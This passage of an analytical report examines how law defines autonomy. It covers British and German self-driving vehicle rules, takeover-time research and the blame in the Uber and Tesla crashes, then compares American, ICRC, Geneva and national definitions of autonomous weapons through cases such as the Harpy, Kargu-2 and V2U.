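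Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of the scheme needs further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, ordinary British motorists in late 2026 do not yet have the immunity, and anyone who looks away because a car appears to be driving itself is still legally the driver.

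Germany legislated earlier and in two steps. A 2017 amendment to its Road Traffic Act lets a driver turn away from the traffic while an automated system drives, provided the driver stays alert enough to take over without delay when the system signals or when circumstances make the need obvious. This arrangement is close to level 3. A second amendment, in force since July 2021, permits vehicles with no driver in approved operating areas, which is close to level 4.

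The 2021 law requires a technical supervisor in place of a driver. The supervisor must be a human who can switch off the driving function remotely and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue by itself. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly. If the vehicle meets a problem it cannot solve, it must stop safely and wait. The supervisor's job is therefore much narrower than a driver's, and an investigator can ask whether the supervisor should have approved a particular manoeuvre without treating the supervisor as the driver. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, pays for harm regardless of fault and must also insure the supervisor's liability.

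### The same crash at two levels

A car is travelling along a British motorway at 100 kilometres an hour with its driving feature on, while the person behind the wheel reads messages on the car's built-in screen. A van has broken down in the lane ahead. The car does not brake, and the collision injures the van's driver.

If the feature is level 2, the motorist who was reading was the driver. The police can prosecute the motorist for careless or dangerous driving, and the injured van driver can claim against the motorist, whose insurer will normally pay. The manufacturer becomes involved only if someone argues that the product was defective.

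Now suppose the same collision involved a level 3 feature that the government had authorised under the 2024 Act, and the car gave no warning. The person reading was the user-in-charge and was allowed to look away, so the immunity applies and the motorist is a witness rather than a defendant. The authorised self-driving entity has to explain the failure to the regulator. The insurer compensates the van driver directly under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, possibly the manufacturer.

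The result changes again if the car detected the van early and prompted the person to take over, but the person kept reading until the allowed time had passed. The immunity has then ended, and the motorist can be prosecuted as a driver. An authorised level 3 feature therefore shifts responsibility to the company only until the handover period ends, so it matters a great deal how long people need to take over.

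Under German law, the level of automation would have less effect on who pays. The keeper's insurer pays in all three versions, because the keeper's liability does not depend on fault. The level mainly affects whether the driver personally did anything wrong.

### How long people take to resume driving

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, most of them in simulators. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a request to take over, but the averages for separate experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. They took longer if they were holding a phone or another device, and responded faster when the situation was urgent.

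In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long 26 people in a simulator took to resume control when the car prompted them and there was no hazard ahead. Individual times ranged from about 2 to about 26 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 700 metres in 26 seconds.

Some of that range reflects choice, because drivers who see no danger finish what they are doing before they take over. The slowest would probably have responded faster if a van had been in the way. But the fast averages come largely from experiments that forced a quick response, and a hand on the wheel does not prove that the driver has understood the scene. The earlier findings on supervisors who lose track of events suggest that drivers take longer to regain an understanding of the scene than to take hold of the wheel.

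An average is also the wrong figure for a rule that can make a passenger a defendant, because the rule has to allow for slow people. An existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping, No. 157, normally makes the car wait at least ten seconds after asking the person to take over before it starts an emergency stop. That is much longer than 2.7 seconds, but too short for the slowest people in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment. SAE International's "several seconds" is vaguer. The exact figure matters less for safety if the car can stop safely when nobody responds, but that does not settle whether the person who failed to respond deserves blame.

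### Blame in two real crashes

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes one way this division of roles can go wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly protect a machine and the company behind it, by absorbing the blame for a failure over which the operator had only limited control. The idea applies when the blame lands on the nearest human and that human had little real power to prevent the harm. It helps to test these two conditions separately.

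In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Vasquez had been looking down at a phone for much of the trip.

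Uber was developing the system to eventually work without a driver. SAE International classifies such a feature as level 4 even during a test, and the user of a level 4 feature does not have to monitor the driving. Vasquez's duty to watch came entirely from the job. Britain's definition describes the situation better, because under it a car is not travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately.

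The Board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of its operators, its failure to guard against their complacency, Herzberg's crossing where she did, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, but accepted a guilty plea in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, for which Vasquez received three years of supervised probation.

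The first part of Elish's idea fits well, because the criminal case held only the person closest to the brake responsible. The second part fits poorly, because Vasquez could see the road, had working brakes and had one main task, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the collision. Vasquez deserved some blame, but it seems unfair that Uber's decisions, which made inattention both likely and deadly, had no criminal consequences, although the company settled with members of Herzberg's family. Training may help with part of the problem. *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (SAE International, 2026) set out a procedure for certifying the skills of such test drivers eight years after the crash, but certification does not make it easier to stay attentive during an uneventful night shift.

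The second crash happened in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a level 2 feature, turned on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with the plaintiffs, and the case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami.

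Tesla's defence was that McGee, as the driver, had to supervise the car, but had looked away and had overridden the automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads for which it was not designed. The SAE scheme requires features at levels 3 and 4 to prevent use outside their operating domain, the conditions for which they were designed, but does not require this of features at levels 1 and 2. Tesla could therefore meet the definition of level 2 and still sell a car that let McGee use a motorway feature on a road that ended at a junction.

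In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

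McGee fits Elish's idea of a crumple zone poorly because he had more control than it assumes. He could have left the phone on the floor. The jury gave him most of the fault, but that did not shield Tesla. The level 2 label established that McGee was the driver, and the jury then went on to examine Tesla's design and warnings. How far product law lets courts examine software in general this way is a separate question.

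Britain's 2024 Act is meant to address misleading labels before they lead to a crash. It makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in terms reserved for authorised ones, or in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can safely drive itself without their attention.

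## Weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention

People who draft weapons rules classify a weapon by whether a person or the machine chooses what to attack, and pay little attention to how much of the mission the machine performs. By this test, a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not autonomous if an operator picks every target, but a much cruder device that homes in on whatever radar it detects is autonomous. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes American policy as categorizing weapons by the operator's role in targeting rather than by how advanced the technology is.

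### The American categories

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive, numbered 3000.09, has three categories, although operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones.

| Category | What puts a weapon in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Once active, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator | A munition that patrols an area and attacks any enemy radar it detects |
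| Operator-supervised autonomous | It meets the test for an autonomous weapon, and its design lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | The Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Semi-autonomous | Its users intend it to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | A missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot chose |

The directive's semi-autonomous category includes more than remote-controlled weapons. It also covers missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody can correct them, if their users follow tactics that make the sensor likely to find only the targets an operator selected. A weapon's category therefore depends partly on crew training. A missile that recognises tanks is semi-autonomous when an operator picks one tank and fires at it, but autonomous when sent to search a valley for any tank it can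 find.

Two of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon are the same before development and before fielding: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. Four groups of weapons do not need them:

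- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are designed to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at objects
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone's radio

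An autonomous weapon that fires at people is not exempt from review by senior officials, even if it guards a base and a soldier supervises it. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also doesn't cover a drone whose makers gave it an autonomous mode, even if it has only ever fired on an operator's order. This limit deals with much of the overlap between the American tests of capability and intended use, at least for deciding which weapons need the review.

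### The ICRC's definition

The ICRC wants new treaty rules, so its definition has to work for every country's weapons and has no approval procedure attached. Its expert meeting report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), focused on autonomy in a weapon's "critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. Its 2021 position describes a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person launches the weapon or switches it on, and it strikes later, when its sensors detect something that matches a "target profile", a general description such as the heat and shape of a tank. The user does not choose the particular target and may not know when or where the strike will happen.

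Most weapons fall into the same category under the ICRC's description and the American test, but mines do not. The American directive excludes them, while the ICRC calls them rudimentary autonomous weapons because a mine goes off under a person or vehicle that its user never chose. The two probably also differ on groups of targets. If an operator approves a formation of ten tanks and the weapon picks three of them, American policy treats the operator as having selected the targets. Under the ICRC's description, the user did not choose those three, so the weapon seems autonomous.

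The ICRC proposes to ban only some of the weapons its definition covers. In a working paper for the last Geneva session, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It would restrict the others to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and military radars, which are military however they are used. An autonomous weapon could not attack a school occupied by soldiers, even though the soldiers' use of it may make it a lawful target. Governments can accept a broad definition more easily when the rules based on it distinguish between weapons in this way.

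### Five weapons, as built and as used

The Harpy, an Israeli drone dating from the early 1990s, detects enemy radar signals and destroys the radars by crashing into them. According to Just Security, it is arguably autonomous under the American definition. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of signal, but usually not the particular radar. However, if they launched it at a known radar station and had good reason to think that no other radar was in range, they would have selected the target themselves, and the Harpy could count as semi-autonomous for that launch.

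C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) systems protect bases from incoming fire. The best-known American version is a Phalanx gun on a trailer. Like the naval gun, it can fire by itself or wait for a soldier's authorisation, partly to protect friendly aircraft. It is capable of operating autonomously, but whether it does so depends on how the crew runs it. This distinction matters little under American policy, since the exemption for defending staffed bases applies when a soldier supervises the gun. The ICRC's proposed restrictions would hardly affect it either, because its targets, such as mortar shells in flight, are clearly military objects.

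The Kargu-2, a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM, shows how hard it can be to establish whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible use by the Libyan government's side against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had worked as a fully autonomous weapon. STM disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

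An operator can choose a target before the data link fails, so a missing link does not prove that the weapon chose the target itself. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing contact. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course and detonate without a radio signal. Those drones were semi-autonomous by the American test. To apply that test to the Libyan strikes, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had selected those convoys and fighters before the link was lost, which the wreckage is unlikely to show.

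Anduril's Altius presents the opposite problem, because the dispute is about a capability that its users reportedly leave unused. The company has marketed the drone as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. As the first section described, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. The marketing would put the drone in the operator-supervised category, while the chief executive's statement would put it in the semi-autonomous one. If the autonomous mode is part of the design, the drone needs senior review under American policy in either case. Just Security warns that contractors will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, which is a good reason not to classify the drone by the company's description.

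Ukrainian intelligence identified the V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025, as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and engage targets where jamming has cut off radio control. If the reports are right, the drone can attack without further human intervention and is used that way, so it is autonomous under both the American and ICRC definitions. The reports come from Russia's enemy, but they fit the drone's purpose, since a weapon built to work under heavy jamming cannot depend on an operator to approve its strikes by radio.

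CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but also concludes that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Bondar and Mande apply a demanding engineering standard to end-to-end autonomy, under which a person gives the machine a goal and the machine plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. A weapon could fall well short of that standard and still select and engage targets, which is all that the American definition requires. A report that "no autonomous weapon exists" may therefore be correct by the engineering standard but not help a lawyer decide whether a weapon meets the American definition.

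### From the 2025 drafts to paragraph 25

After three years of work on the text under a Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, the Geneva experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 of the report characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The table compares that paragraph's main sentence, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), with the December 2025 draft and a later draft that Sari (2026) quotes in a paper on target selection.

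| Part of the test | December 2025 | Mid-2026 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How weapon and technology fit together | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | "operating together" |
| Capability | "can" | "can" | "is capable of" |
| Functions | Identify, select and engage | Identify, select and engage | Identify, select and engage "in a way that results in loss of life" |
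| Absent human | "a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "a human operating the system" | "a human being operating the system" |

The American and ICRC definitions both omit the word "identify". A 2024 version of the Geneva text had "identify and/or select", which a weapon could satisfy by doing either. On a literal reading, a weapon meets "identify, select, and engage" only if it does all three. Adding "identify" matters most for simple weapons. A pressure mine explodes under a tank or a tractor, so it engages a target and, in a loose sense, selects one, but it hardly identifies anything. Governments that want such weapons left out of the definition have a reason to favour including "identify".

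The word "identify" poses a risk for governments that want broad coverage. A state could argue that its drone only matches signals against a stored list and so does not identify anything, or that a human identified the targets in advance by describing them. The draft by the GGE on LAWS rules out the second argument by specifying that a weapon stays within the characterisation even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The first argument is also weak, because engineers normally use "automated identification" to mean matching sensor data to a description, but the text still leaves room for a state to try it.

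#### Capability instead of purpose

At the final session, some delegations wanted to tie the test to a weapon's purpose. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the 31 August debate, records Ireland opposing "designed to" as a loophole. The next day's United Nations transcript records Israel asking for components that operate together "to identify, select, and engage" a target, arguing that "to" linked the components more clearly to those functions. Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada and Belgium supported a British proposal to keep "can". The final text uses "is capable of", so neither a weapon's design purpose nor its primary function counts.

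This choice means the definition covers the Altius if its software can complete an attack alone, even if every customer requires an operator's approval. It also covers the Kargu-2 if that drone can select targets, regardless of what happened in Libya. A test of design purpose would have given STM a much better argument for excluding the Kargu-2, because the company says it intends an operator to perform the strike. A test of primary function might have excluded a reconnaissance drone that carries a missile and has a rarely used autonomous mode.

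The capability test is the better choice for an international rule because governments can examine a weapon's software and test it, but they can seldom prove what its makers or users intended. The test also covers weapons that a state never runs autonomously, which is a minor drawback if the rules mostly concern testing and use but would be a much bigger one under an outright ban.

#### Whether the weapon has to kill

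Greece, Israel and South Korea, among others, wanted the main sentence to mention lethal force because the group's mandate concerned lethal weapons. Panama objected that the word "lethal" has no basis in international humanitarian law, which also protects civilians from injury and their property from damage. Belgium feared that the addition would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons.

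The compromise put loss of life in the main sentence and qualified it in subparagraph (b). During the debate, New Zealand said that "lethal" should refer to what a weapon is capable of, even if a particular use only injures someone or destroys an object. The chair likewise explained that a system with the relevant capability stays within the characterisation whenever anyone uses it. A Harpy that destroys an unattended radar is therefore covered, because it could equally have killed the radar's crew, but a system that can only jam radio signals is probably not covered.

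C-RAM is a harder case because it shoots at shells and kills no one when it works as intended. But according to the chair, the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement. If the gun's software would accept a crewed aircraft as a target, the gun is capable of killing the crew, and its defensive purpose does not exclude it from the text.

### Targets that people have already chosen

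Paragraph 25 excludes weapons that attack targets people have chosen. Without this exception, it would cover an ordinary guided missile, which needs no human help once a pilot has fired it at a particular aircraft. Under subparagraph (a), a weapon stays within the characterisation even if people set the characteristics of its targets beforehand, but it falls outside if the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

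Several delegations preferred "group of specific targets", which the ICRC had suggested. Bangladesh explained that people may choose a specific group without choosing each member, so the weapon can still select which members to hit, whereas in a group of specific targets a human has chosen every one. South Korea thought the extra precision was redundant, Spain thought the word "specific" already covered the group, and the chair's phrase remained in the text.

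CNAS (2021) describes an existing kind of weapon that works in two stages. An operator selects a concentrated group of targets, and a carrier flies there and releases smaller guided munitions above it. Each of these then selects and engages its own target without human intervention. Because people have chosen the group, though not the individual vehicles, the weapon is outside the Geneva text as adopted and semi-autonomous in American terms. The wording that Bangladesh supported would have covered it.

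Brazil raised a different objection, that the exception takes no account of time. Ireland agreed, saying that the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's assessment of the target becomes. Delegations then considered tightening the exception by requiring people to determine, as well as the target, the "moment of engagement", the "circumstances of engagement" (suggested by Britain) or the "timing of attack" (suggested by the United States).

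Israel replied that the essential question was who determined the target, and that a human had already made the critical judgement by then. Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack, because the weather changes and the enemy reacts. It suggested requiring people to take the anticipated circumstances into account. China noted that some weapons since the First World War have been activated passively, so their users cannot know exactly when they will go off. In China's view, requiring people to determine that moment would cover many weapons that are not autonomous.

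### When the tanks scatter

This exception matters greatly in the first section's example, where a commander approved a tank formation as a target, but the tanks scattered before the drones arrived.

Whether the commander still counts as having selected the targets depends on how the group is defined. If it is defined as certain individual tanks, wherever they go, the approval remains valid after they scatter, but only if the drones can tell those tanks from others. A drone that recognises only a model of tank cannot do this. It would attack any tank of that model, including one from another unit or one whose crew was trying to surrender, even though its operators had approved attacks only on the group.

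The tanks might instead count as a group because they are close together. Norway took this view in Geneva, saying that a group of targets has a clear common identity when its members are in the same place at the same time, like a convoy moving down a particular road. It thought that enemy combatants in different parts of a battlefield were not such a group, even if an operator had singled out each of them. On Norway's reading, the formation stops being a specific group when it disperses. The drones would then fall under the Geneva text, and under the American directive the commander would be using them as autonomous weapons, possibly without the senior review that such weapons need.

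Someone might instead define the group by area and approve an attack on any tank within a certain boundary. A tank travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in twenty minutes, so if the tanks could go in any direction, the drones would have to search a circle of more than 300 square kilometres to be sure of finding the whole formation. Approving an attack on every tank in an area that size amounts to approving a category of target, limited only by location.

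Norway's reading is the most workable of the three, because a drone can check whether vehicles are still close together more easily than it can recognise individual tanks. Israel's argument is strong for a target that nothing else resembles, such as a particular warship, which hours later is still the target the commander chose, but it is much weaker for a group of tanks that look like every other tank of their model.

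Neither the American directive nor the chair's explanation in the United Nations transcript of the final day defines when a formation stops being a specific group. Just Security suggests the Pentagon should define the limits of a specific target group. A rule could require the commander to set an expiry time, or to have the drones abandon the attack if the tanks have separated.

An expiry time would also clarify who must explain an unlawful strike. If the drones struck within the limit, investigators could examine the commander's choice of target and time. If the drones kept searching past the limit, investigators would turn to the people who built, tested or approved a weapon that did not stop. Without a limit, the commander can say that the drones attacked something other than what the order named, and the designers can say that the commander ordered an attack on tanks.

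### The November 2026 conference

Governments adopted the experts' report by consensus, but some did so without enthusiasm. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting of the committee preparing for the next conference, Austria said the result was well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also judged that the report did not fully reflect the talks' progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

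The CCW's members, who decide by consensus, met in Geneva in November and did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding.

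Paragraph 25 is thus a working text that creates no duties of its own. Before the adoption, Türkiye, where the Kargu-2's manufacturer is based, stated for the record that it considered the paragraph descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. Negotiators can still reopen any part of it, and they will probably want to once they know what the instrument requires, because a government's view of a definition depends on the duties attached to it. The report's provisions on human control and responsibility, which a later section examines, are equally provisional.

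### Whether targeting software is itself a weapon

On 5 June 2026 a US presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, the day before the Geneva experts adopted their report.

Bondar and Mande argue that the update will matter only if it changes the definition of an autonomous weapon system. They note that the American test concerns what a system does, not what type of object it is. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines what to strike and when is therefore selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense. In practice, though, people apply the category to the drone or missile that delivers the explosive, so the software that makes the lethal decision could escape the review that the directive exists to provide. They would define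 an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software that commands munitions, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

Suppose that a program picks a truck from a live video feed and sends its coordinates to a missile that can only fly to the coordinates it receives. The missile cannot select targets, so by itself it is not autonomous. It is not properly semi-autonomous either, because no human operator selected the truck. Officials who examined only the missile would find an ordinary guided weapon, and they would have to examine it together with the program to see the autonomy.

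Most of the evidence in *Defining Autonomy* comes from the war in Ukraine. Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine coordinates its own with a program called Delta, which began in 2016 as a volunteers' digital map. Delta now combines video, satellite images and data from acoustic sensors, and keeps drones out of each other's way. But Bondar and Mande report that a typical strike by one small drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Delta as they describe it therefore does not meet their definition, and their argument depends largely on how they expect such software to develop.

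They also describe the proposal's scope inconsistently. Their definition covers software that can select and engage targets without a human, but elsewhere they write that the directive would cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries or ranks intelligence reports for an analyst. Requiring senior officials to review all such programs would probably worsen the confusion Kahn described over the existing review.

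A Just Security article argues for a narrower update to the directive rather than a wholesale overhaul. It says the directive should explain more precisely how its categories apply to particular weapons and groups of targets. It also says the directive should settle where "agentic warfare" belongs, which is the company Scale AI's term for AI systems that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. In the version the article describes, such systems mostly propose courses of action to commanders, and it is unclear where that falls in the Pentagon's categories.

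The two positions are fairly close. Just Security accepts that a weapon may become one part of a larger network, and that policies focused on the weapon would then be harder to sustain. The Pentagon's general definition of a weapon system already includes the related equipment a weapon needs to work. A sentence in the directive confirming that this equipment includes targeting software would close the gap in the missile example without a new definition of autonomy. The narrower update therefore seems better, provided it includes that sentence.

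The Geneva experts went some way towards the same result when they replaced "functionally integrated" with "operating together". The chair said the meaning was the same. EJIL: Talk! doubts this, because parts of a network can operate together without anyone having designed them as a unit. One sensor might find a target, another confirm it and a third guide the weapon, and the combination might be different an hour later, so nobody could list the weapon's parts in advance. States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must check whether new weapons are lawful. They might have to check a sensor or program too, merely because it could feed into an autonomous attack.

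Neither the American nor the Geneva wording covers software that only advises. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that an earlier Geneva draft would not cover AI systems that support targeting decisions, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. The final text still covers only systems that operate without intervention by a human operator. An officer who approves each target on a list compiled by software is intervening, even if the approval takes a few seconds. A military can therefore keep such software outside these definitions by having one person approve its choices, and that person then has to answer for them.

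## Weapons definitions that require understanding, learning or no off switch

Britain, China and France have each defined autonomous weapons so strictly that almost no existing weapon qualifies. Britain's definition required the machine to understand its commander's purpose, China's required it to learn and to be impossible to switch off, and France's required it to have no link to the chain of command. A government that uses one of these definitions can support a ban on autonomous weapons and still keep nearly everything in its arsenal.

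### Britain: understanding what a commander wants

British doctrine on uncrewed aircraft described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" (quoted in Taddeo and Blanchard, *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2022). The system would choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight, although a human might still be present. In Geneva in 2016, British diplomats added that it would understand what a commander intends to do and why, rather than just follow rules.

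The Phalanx fails this test even in automatic mode, and so does the V2U, because a drone can match camera images to a list of targets without understanding the attack's purpose. Britain could therefore announce that it had no plans to develop autonomous weapons and still be free to build drones that meet the American definition. The campaign group Article 36, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, objected that such statements could "appear progressive without actually applying any constraint".

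Understanding is also very hard to verify. Suppose a commander orders a drone to stop a convoy from reaching a bridge, and the bridge collapses before the drone arrives. A system that understood the order would break off the attack, since destroying the convoy no longer serves the commander's purpose. An inspector can test whether the drone does this, but a programmer could get the same result with a rule that cancels the mission if the bridge is gone. The drone's owner can therefore always claim that it only follows rules, and no test of its behaviour can disprove this.

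Taddeo and Blanchard thought AI systems were very unlikely to gain the abilities in the British definition. That forecast looks much less reliable in 2026, when language models can turn loosely worded instructions into long plans and revise them as circumstances change. If that behaviour is enough to meet the British definition, the definition might cover a drone directed by a language model but still exclude the V2U, even though the V2U is nearly as dangerous to people on the ground.

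Britain has since moved away from this test. It adopted NATO's broader definition of an autonomous system without dropping its own, which left it with two thresholds. In December 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and in early 2024 the government declined. At the final Geneva session in 2026, British delegates backed the capability test, which doesn't require understanding.

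### France: no link to the chain of command

In a 2016 working paper, France described lethal autonomous weapons as future systems that "do not currently exist". They would work without any human supervision and have no communication or control link to the military chain of command. France expected them to teach themselves and to select targets by criteria that nobody had programmed, which would make them unpredictable.

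Whether a weapon has a link to its commanders depends on whether one considers only its flight or also the decision to launch it. A V2U flying through heavy jamming has no working radio link, so it might meet the French definition during the flight. But if the decision to launch counts as a link, no weapon that a military deploys could meet it. France probably meant something close to this second reading, because its diplomats wrote that no such weapon existed when the Harpy, which selects a radar to attack after launch, was already more than twenty years old.

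France later built its policy on a distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous weapons, which it described as able to change their own operating rules beyond the framework set for them. It accepted partially autonomous weapons, which may identify and engage targets within limits that commanders set. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European countries proposed a similar division in Geneva. They would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The French approach would almost certainly regulate the Harpy and the V2U but not ban them.

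### China: five features

China told the Geneva group in 2018 that lethal autonomous weapons should have at least five features. The table applies them to four weapons.

| Feature | What it requires | Anti-personnel mine | Harpy | V2U | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient payload and lethal means | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the whole task | Yes | Yes | Reportedly | No |
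| No termination | No way to stop the device once it has started | Usually | Probably | Perhaps, when jammed | No |
| Indiscriminate effect | Killing and maiming regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| Evolution | Learning by itself and exceeding human expectations | No | No | No known sign | No |

If a weapon must have all five features, none of these four qualifies. The mine, the oldest and simplest of them, comes closest. A ban using this definition would add very little to existing law, because international humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and every weapon with all five features would be indiscriminate by nature.

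If any one of the features were enough, the definition would cover far too much, since lethality alone would ban every rifle. A more plausible version would require lethality and any one of the other four. That would ban the mine, the Harpy and probably the V2U, but also an ordinary artillery shell, which nobody can recall once it is in the air. Requiring both lethality and autonomy, plus one of the remaining three, would exclude the shell, because a gunner aims it. The mine would still be banned, and so would the Harpy and the V2U if nobody can stop them after launch. The Phalanx would be banned only under the first version, where lethality alone is enough.

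China's later statements favour the strictest reading. In 2022 it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have all five features, and acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous but stay under human control, can comply with humanitarian law, and can be suspended by a human at any time. Some weapons fit neither group, such as a Harpy that nobody can recall. No human can suspend it, so it is not acceptable, but it neither learns nor kills indiscriminately, so it is not unacceptable.

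CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) describes how China announced in April 2018 that it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The same day, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements are compatible under the five features because an operator could recall such a swarm. Even if such a swarm met the definition, a ban on use would not stop anyone from developing one.

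In a paper for the November 2025 meeting of the CCW, China (2025) again backed that treaty as the place to negotiate on these weapons. In September 2026 China, France and Britain all let paragraph 25 pass by consensus, although it requires neither understanding nor learning and applies whether or not anyone can switch the weapon off. The paragraph identifies the weapons under discussion, so these governments can accept its broad description and still argue that a treaty should prohibit only the fully autonomous or "unacceptable" ones.

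### Whether a narrow definition is worth having

Few governments would give up the Phalanx and C-RAM. They could keep both under a narrow definition, which excludes these weapons, or under a broad one with lighter duties for defensive weapons, as in the American directive.

The argument from novelty is better, because a weapon that goes on learning in the field is no longer the weapon that lawyers and engineers tested. This makes it difficult for a state to meet its duty to review new weapons. Requiring evolution in the definition addresses only part of this problem. Drones that cannot learn by themselves change just as much if their manufacturer collects combat footage and retrains them every week. A rule that required a fresh review after any significant change would cover both cases without making learning part of the definition of autonomy.

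Supporters can also point out that states find it easier to renounce a weapon they do not yet own. CCW members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had fielded them in war. But it was clear what a blinding laser was and an inspector could recognise one, whereas there is no comparable test for a machine that understands intent.

The main drawback of these definitions is that they delay regulation. Weapons that already raise questions about human control stay outside the rule while negotiators discuss weapons that may never exist, and a government can cite the absence of such weapons as a reason to wait. Russia argued in 2017 that humankind's understanding of these weapons was too approximate to justify preventive restrictions. Understanding, learning and the lack of an off switch seem more useful as reasons for stricter duties than as conditions for having any duties.

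### Taddeo and Blanchard's comparison

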